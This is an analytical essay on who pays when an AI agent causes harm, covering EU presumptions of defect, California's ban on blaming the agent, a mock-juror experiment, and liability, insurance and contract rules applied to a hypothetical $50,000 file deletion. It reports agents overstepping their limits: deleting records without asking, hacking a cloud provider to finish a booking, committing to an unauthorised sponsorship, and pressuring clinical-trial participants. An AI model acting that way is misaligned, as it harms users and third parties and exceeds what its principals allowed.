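The court must presume that the agent was defective if the deployer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if it lacked logging that safety law requires.

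The Directive also makes causation easier to prove. Once a claimant has proved a defect, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typically consistent with the defect. Lost photographs are typical of an agent that deletes files without asking, so the customer wouldn't have to prove that the missing step causes nine deletions in ten.

Another presumption covers cases that remain excessively difficult to prove after disclosure, for instance because the claimant would have to explain an AI system's inner workings. The claimant then only has to show that the defect is a likely cause. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes the 2017 ruling *Sanofi Pasteur* as a precursor. In that vaccine case, the EU's Court of Justice let national courts infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

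The deployer can rebut all of these presumptions, but harm rates alone may not be enough. Suppose a court finds that the higher temperature made an agent defective and presumes that it caused a customer's loss. Harm rates of 10 in 10,000 at the lower temperature and 15 in 10,000 at the higher one are consistent with any probability of causation from 33% to 100%. The customer loses under the ordinary rule because the probability might be only 33%, but the deployer may lose under the presumption because it might be 100%. National courts could still accept the 33% figure as a sufficient rebuttal. If they don't, the deployer will need records of the run's random draws, so it has a reason to keep them.

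## Dividing liability among developer, deployer and user

Even if firm A proves that the missing confirmation step caused its $50,000 loss, a court still has to divide that loss among the developer, the deployer and firm A itself. Firm A is in an awkward position because it is both the victim and the user who gave the agent the task, and it kept no backup of its records.

### Blaming the agent

The companies could try to avoid the question by arguing that the agent acted on its own. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316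 (Krell)* (2025), which analyses a bill to ban such arguments, recounts the case and says there were no examples of a defendant succeeding with this defence.

From 1 January 2026, California law bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the alleged harm (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that judges might then exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved. Legislators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify the point (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). Defendants can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and the victim's burden of proof is unchanged.

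In California, the deployer can't defend itself by saying that the agent chose to delete the records. It can argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, that a confirmation step wouldn't have prevented it, or that firm A should have made a backup. The law doesn't mention randomness. A deployer that blames an unlucky sample is either still blaming the agent, which the law forbids, or arguing that the outcome was unforeseeable. The second argument is allowed but weak, because the deployer could have measured how often the agent caused harm. The law also applies to users, so firm A couldn't blame the agent if its own customers sued over lost orders.

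A Singapore court has treated predictable software as a special case. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a glitch at a cryptocurrency exchange led to automatic trades at about 250 times the market rate. To reverse them, the exchange had to show that the other party knew about the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading program. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and more than 20 legal experts, notes that the program in that case was deterministic. An agent may make choices its programmer never thought of, so examining what the programmer knew may reveal nothing. The minority would have considered whether any reasonable trader would have seen the trades as a mistake. That test works equally well for a sampled agent, since anyone would recognise the deletion of firm A's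 records as a mistake.

Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* explains in general terms why the law doesn't need to treat AI as a person. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a summary by the lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), says the paper separates status (who counts as a legal person) from attribution (whose act or intention the law takes something to be). Gervais and Nay write that "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." Courts can treat an agent's behaviour as the conduct of the people or companies behind it, just as they attribute employees' intentions to a company.

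Their five factors for treating conduct as intentional are how far the agent went beyond its instructions, whether it persisted past obstacles, whether its makers designed it to win trust, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and where it operates. These factors don't determine how a court should divide $50,000, because the conduct might be attributable to the developer, the deployer, the user or several of them.

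### Shares by fault

In the United States, a jury usually assigns each party a percentage of the fault. In most states, a victim who was partly at fault receives correspondingly less. A few states award nothing to a victim who was at fault at all, and some others award nothing to one who bears half the fault or more. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* describes a 2026 Colorado law that applies the percentage method to AI by dividing liability for certain discriminatory automated decisions between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

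An advantage of this method is that it can divide liability according to the control each party had. The deployer pays for leaving out the confirmation step, the developer for any carelessness in training, and firm A for having no backup, so each has a reason to take more care. Most of IMDA's group thought that existing law, including contract and negligence, could deal with many cases involving agents.

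Under this method, victims get nothing when everyone has been careful. IMDA's group discussed a hypothetical user, Alice, who asks an agent to sign her up for a class when booking opens at midnight and tells it to check with her before doing anything sensitive. The online document with her details is unavailable and Alice is asleep, so the agent hacks into the cloud provider's servers and exposes strangers' data. The group accepted that this could happen even if every company involved had taken reasonable care. The same is true of an agent that has a confirmation step but still deletes someone's records in 1 run in 10,000.

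The percentages are also rough. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* reports an experiment in which mock jurors usually agreed with a standard theory of blame about which party was more to blame, but were much less consistent about how much. When a juror judged two parties alike in their causal role and in their duty and ability to prevent the harm, the juror gave them shares within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Randomly shuffling the same shares among the parties would have produced a rate of 27%.

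### Where blame goes when the AI cannot carry it

That experiment was mainly meant to find out what happens to blame that people would like to place on the AI. The 199 participants were Americans with university degrees, recruited online. Each judged two of four invented cases in which somebody had lost $100,000. One case resembles firm A's. An electronics store and a restaurant share a server, and the restaurant's owner asks an agent to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full and, without asking, deletes old data, most of which belongs to the store. The store's owner had ignored two emails recommending backups.

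The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. In the lost data case, the AI received some of the fault in 37% of the answers. The researchers then explained that an AI can't be legally at fault and had everyone divide the fault again among the other three.

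Three participants handled this differently, though all had given 15% to the AI, 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer and 35% to the user.

| Participant's second answer | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Spread it in proportion to the first answer | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved blame towards the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

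In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the victim, the user or both. Rescaling accounts for part of this, as in the table's second row. But in 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or user received more than rescaling alone would give them.

Firm A is at greater risk from this than the store's owner was, because it is both the user and the victim and so bears the blame assigned to either. Suppose a jury is first inclined to assign 40% of the fault to the deployer, 30% to the agent, 20% to firm A and 10% to the developer. If the agent's share moves to the deployer, firm A recovers $40,000. If it moves to firm A, firm A's fault rises to 50% and it recovers $25,000, or nothing in a state that bars recovery by victims who bear half the fault.

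Real jurors hear lawyers and argue with each other, while these participants read a paragraph alone. The researchers also wrote the cases so that fault would fall near the legal thresholds. The exact percentages may not carry over to a courtroom, but a judge can still warn jurors not to treat the agent's share as leftover blame.

In the last part of the experiment, participants learned how the percentages of fault they assigned would affect compensation. Some learned about joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the full amount owed from any defendant at fault. Participants who wanted to help the victim could assign a rich deployer a token 1%, but hardly anyone did. Across the four threshold rules, 10 of 258 answers crossed the threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't learned of such a rule. The researchers conclude that legislators could apply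 joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would invent fault. The rule would protect firm A if the deployer went bankrupt, but it wouldn't restore money firm A had lost by taking on the agent's blame.

### The deployer as employer

The agent's share of the compensation would not go unpaid if the law added it to the deployer's share, as it does with employees and their employers. An employer owes compensation for harm that employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), the jury gave 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%.

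The argument for this rule is that it treats agents and people consistently, which Ayres and Balkin also sought to do with their standard of care. If a maintenance company's technician deleted firm A's customer records, the company would have to pay, and it shouldn't owe less because it sent an agent instead. Firm A also wouldn't have to prove that the deployer should have added a confirmation step, only that the deletion would have been careless if a person had done it.

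But it isn't obvious who the employer is. The deployer supplied the agent, while firm A gave it the task, much as a business directs a temporary worker from an agency. Employers also aren't liable when an employee abandons the job for purposes of their own, which lawyers call a frolic. Applied literally to agents, this exception would give the deployer a better defence the further an agent strayed from its task, which would reward deployers for building agents that behave strangely.

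*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) uses the frolic exception to protect the user instead. If an agent drops the user's goal and pursues another, the user isn't responsible and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. If the agent pursues the user's goal by means the user never approved, Yao compares it to an independent contractor, whose client usually isn't responsible for how the work is done. The developer or deployer that gave the agent its dangerous powers is then responsible for them.

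In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The sponsorship was a way to get what he wanted, but he had never authorised it. Firm A's case is similar, because deleting files was a way to free disk space.

Yao proposes that courts measure such agents against a "Reasonable Agent" standard with four parts:

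1. The agent gets confirmation before any high-risk action, such as an irreversible one.
2. It shows how uncertain its advice is and where the advice comes from.
3. It checks during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal.
4. Whoever controls the logs keeps records that would reveal tampering.

The deployer fails the first part, and if it kept no logs, a court could hold that against it. A judge can check most of this by looking at how the agent works, without estimating a harm rate. But Yao concedes that people may get used to confirming without reading, and a standard based on features would be satisfied equally by a confirmation step that stops nine deletions in ten and one that stops none.

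The distinction between pursuing an assigned goal by strange means and pursuing a new goal also works poorly for sampled agents. The same prompt could lead to an unauthorised shortcut on one run and a different aim on another. The user's share of the liability would then depend on the random draws, even though the user did the same thing both times.

### Strict liability for the developer

The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on lawsuits to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken at face value, this would make developers pay whenever their models do harm, though "creators" could cover both the company that trained the model and the company that built the agent. Eastland (2026),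 in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays.

Developers can often prevent harm for all their customers at once. Suppose retraining a model costs $1 million and halves the rate of wrong deletions across 100 million runs by many deployers' agents. If those agents are like firm A's, the developer would spend one cent a run to prevent $25 of expected loss. No deployer could do this for itself. Developers can also spread the cost of accidents through their prices. Justice Roger Traynor of California made this argument about manufacturers in 1944, in a case about an exploding Coca-Cola bottle.

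The difficulty is that the developer would pay $50,000 for a deletion that the deployer's confirmation step would probably have prevented, even though the developer doesn't control the deployer's choices. IMDA's group also worried that strict liability would treat companies that invest in safety the same as those that don't. That objection is weaker, because safer companies would have fewer losses to pay for. A more practical concern is the cost of working out who ultimately pays. IMDA's paper considers having one company compensate the victim first and then recover shares from the others, which would at least spare the victim the expensive technical dispute.

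The proposals in Washington differ in what a victim would have to prove. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Firm A's customers are clearly third parties, since they never dealt with any AI company, but Firm A itself might not be one.

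Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a narrower bill after incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. It covers both criminal and civil liability for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and developers would be liable if they knew or should have known their agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. "Should have known" is the language of negligence, so prosecutors could charge a developer that never intended a break-in. The bill probably wouldn't help firm A, whose agent deleted files it had permission to delete.

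The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill from a campaign group. It would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, but only for catastrophes: at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deployers and users would be exempt. The institute compares developing such models to blasting or storing explosives, which remain dangerous even with reasonable care.

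A single $50,000 loss is far below that threshold, but the bill also counts harm over any 12-month period. At 1 deletion in 1,000 runs, 20 million runs in a year would destroy $1 billion worth of records. If a court added the losses together and treated data as property, many small accidents would legally count as a catastrophe. A less extreme Future of Life Institute (2026) bill would treat powerful models as products under state liability law, so victims could sue over smaller harms by proving a defect.

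### Whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Some lawyers and economists would put the loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. Guido Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff developed this idea in 1972. They would put liability on the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result.

The deployer seems the obvious party to hold liable because its step costs $2, but firm A could have backed up its files. Suppose a backup would have reduced firm A's loss from $50,000 to $2,000, the cost of restoring the files. The table adds the cost of each precaution to the loss still expected per run.

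| Precautions | Total if a backup costs $1 | Total if a backup costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50.00 | $50.00 |
| Confirmation step only | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Backup only | $3.00 | $12.00 |
| Both | $3.20 | $12.20 |

If a backup costs less than $5 a run, firm A can prevent the harm more cheaply than the deployer. It would then bear the whole loss, even though the deployer had left out a step that was worth far more than it cost. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's wording, firm A could reply that it couldn't compare the costs because it didn't know the harm rate, which the deployer could have measured. The deployer would have a much better case if it had disclosed the rate and recommended a backup.

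This approach encourages the cheapest safety measure, whichever party controls it. It is hard for courts to apply, because they have to estimate the cost of every precaution that every party might have taken. It also puts the entire loss on one party, so a change of a few dollars in the price of a backup can shift a $50,000 loss from one company to another. Dividing the loss by percentage of fault is cruder but makes such shifts less abrupt.

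### Making near misses count

None of these rules makes a company liable for taking a terrible risk if no harm results. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is especially concerned about disasters so large that the company responsible could never pay for them. The threat of a $1 billion judgment can't fully deter a company that would go bankrupt at $100 million.

Courts can add punitive damages to a victim's compensation, but normally do so only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes also allowing them without such conduct when an AI does limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse. In one of his examples, an AI running a clinical trial deceives or pressures people into taking part. An ordinary lawsuit could cover the volunteers' injuries, but the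 same system might have done something catastrophic if its goals or abilities had been slightly different. Punitive damages would make the company pay for that wider danger when the smaller harm came to light.

Suppose that the agent's ordinary deletions are only part of the danger. Once in a million runs, a deletion spreads to a payment network and costs $1 billion, of which the deployer and its insurer could pay $100 million. That leaves $900 million that no lawsuit could collect. A million runs also produce about 1,000 ordinary deletions, so the court adds $900,000 to each of those awards:

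$$\frac{\$900\ \text{million}}{1{,}000\ \text{deletions}} = \$900{,}000$$

Firm A would receive $950,000. A deployer that had only $100 million and ignored such awards would go bankrupt after about 105 deletions, or roughly 105,000 runs. The chance that the disaster had already happened by then would be only about 10%, so the awards would probably stop the company first.

Weil's proposal reduces the role of luck because a company that avoids catastrophe still pays damages for having risked it, but only if someone was harmed and sues. Firm B's run endangered the payment network but harmed nobody, so it would lead to no award. Companies would therefore still need a duty to report near misses.

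Other objections concern the size of the award. Calculating it requires an estimate of the one-in-a-million rate, which would take millions of runs to measure by counting. Firm A would also receive a windfall of eighteen times its loss, although a legislature could direct the extra money to a public fund. US Supreme Court rulings are a harder obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that juries may not use them to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Weil's awards would be based mostly on harm that other people could have suffered but didn't.

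### Replacing a $50,000 loss with a premium

Insurance deals with luck differently, by replacing an uncertain loss with a fixed premium. To break even, an insurer has to charge the expected loss, $50 a run. The deployer can insure against having to pay its customers, or firm A can insure its own records. Either way, neither has to cover a $50,000 loss because of one unlucky sample.

If an insurer's expenses take up 30% of premiums, insuring a run costs about $71 without the confirmation step and $7 with it. Adding the $2 step would therefore lower a deployer's premium by $64. If freeing disk space is worth $20 to Firm A, it won't pay $71 to insure the run, and it probably shouldn't have been running that agent at all.

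This works only if the insurer knows the harm rate. Suppose it can't tell the two kinds of agent apart, and half the runs it insures have the confirmation step. It must then charge everyone the average, $27.50 before expenses. Careful deployers pay more than five times their expected loss, so some of them will cancel their policies, and the average for those who remain will rise. Yao suggests that insurers use agents' logs and safeguards to set premiums. Some companies already sell AI liability insurance. HSB, part of Munich Re, introduced a version for small businesses in March 2026.

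The larger danger for an insurer is that many losses arrive together, because the agents share a model. Sampling helps to even out claims by varying the outcome from run to run, but a change to the model can affect every run. If an update raised the harm rate to 1 in 100 for every customer, 10,000 runs would bring in $500,000 in premiums before expenses and lead to about $5 million in claims. An insurer can limit this danger by capping its annual payouts or requiring notice of model changes.

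### What contracts can shift

The developer and the deployer usually agree in advance who pays for accidents. One may indemnify the other, which means promising to cover its liability. If the deployer has indemnified the developer and a court orders the developer to pay firm A $5,000, the deployer has to reimburse the developer. Firm A receives the same amount with or without the indemnity, unless the company that owes it money goes bankrupt.

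A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The deployer's terms of use can limit what firm A recovers, but they can't take away the rights of firm A's customers, who never accepted them. As IMDA's paper points out, these customers also can't enforce the protections in the contracts.

Many software companies limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year. If firm A pays $100 a month, such a cap would reduce its $50,000 claim to $1,200. Courts enforce caps more readily against businesses than against consumers, and many refuse to enforce them when the company that set the cap was grossly negligent or reckless. A deployer that knew its agent's harm rate and didn't disclose it might therefore lose the protection of its cap.

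IMDA's group feared that every company in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving all the risk with the end user, who understands it least. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a developer of powerful models. The institute argues that smaller companies have little ability to test or repair a model they didn't train. That is a good reason to keep the developer responsible for flaws in the model, but not to ban every indemnity, because a deployer that promises to cover losses from its own missing safeguards has a strong incentive to add them.

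### Dividing firm A's $50,000

The next table shows how the main rules divide the loss. It assumes that the court compensates lost data, that firm A has proved causation, and that everyone can pay unless noted. The jury again initially assigns 40% to the deployer, 30% to the agent, 20% to firm A and 10% to the developer. Firm A's 20% reduces its award under the employer and strict liability rules too.

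| Rule | Developer pays | Deployer pays | Firm A bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares by fault, with the agent's share spread in proportion | $7,143 | $28,571 | $14,286 |
| Shares by fault, with the agent's share added to firm A's | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| The same, in a state that bars victims with half the fault | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Deployer answers for the agent as an employer | $5,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 |
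| Employer rule, deployer bankrupt, developer pays only its own share | $5,000 | $0 | $45,000 |
| Employer rule, deployer bankrupt, joint and several liability | $40,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Developer strictly liable | $40,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Developer strictly liable, then recovers the deployer's share | $5,000 | $35,000 | $10,000 |
| Cheapest preventer, if a backup costs $10 | $0 | $50,000 | $0 |
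| Cheapest preventer, if a backup costs $1 | $0 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Terms of use cap the claim at $1,200 and also protect the developer | $0 | $1,200 | $48,800 |

When everyone is solvent, making the developer strictly liable can divide the loss in the same way as the employer rule. But the developer, rather than firm A, then has to pursue the deployer for its share and bear the risk that the deployer can't pay.

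The division also affects whether the deployer will add the confirmation step for its next customers. The step costs $2 a run and prevents $45 of expected loss, so adding it saves the deployer money if the deployer bears more than 4.4% of each loss. Most of the rules that make the deployer pay anything put its share well above that. The $1,200 cap leaves the deployer with only 2.4% of the loss, so the $2 step would reduce its expected loss by only $1.08 a run.

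These figures assume that every victim sues. If only one in ten does, the step pays for itself only if the deployer bears more than 44% of each loss. The deployer's share is still high enough under the employer rule (70%). Under shares by fault, it is high enough if the jury spreads the agent's share in proportion (57%), but not if the jury adds that share to firm A's (40%). Fewer than one in ten may sue, since the experts alone can easily cost more than the $50,000 at stake.
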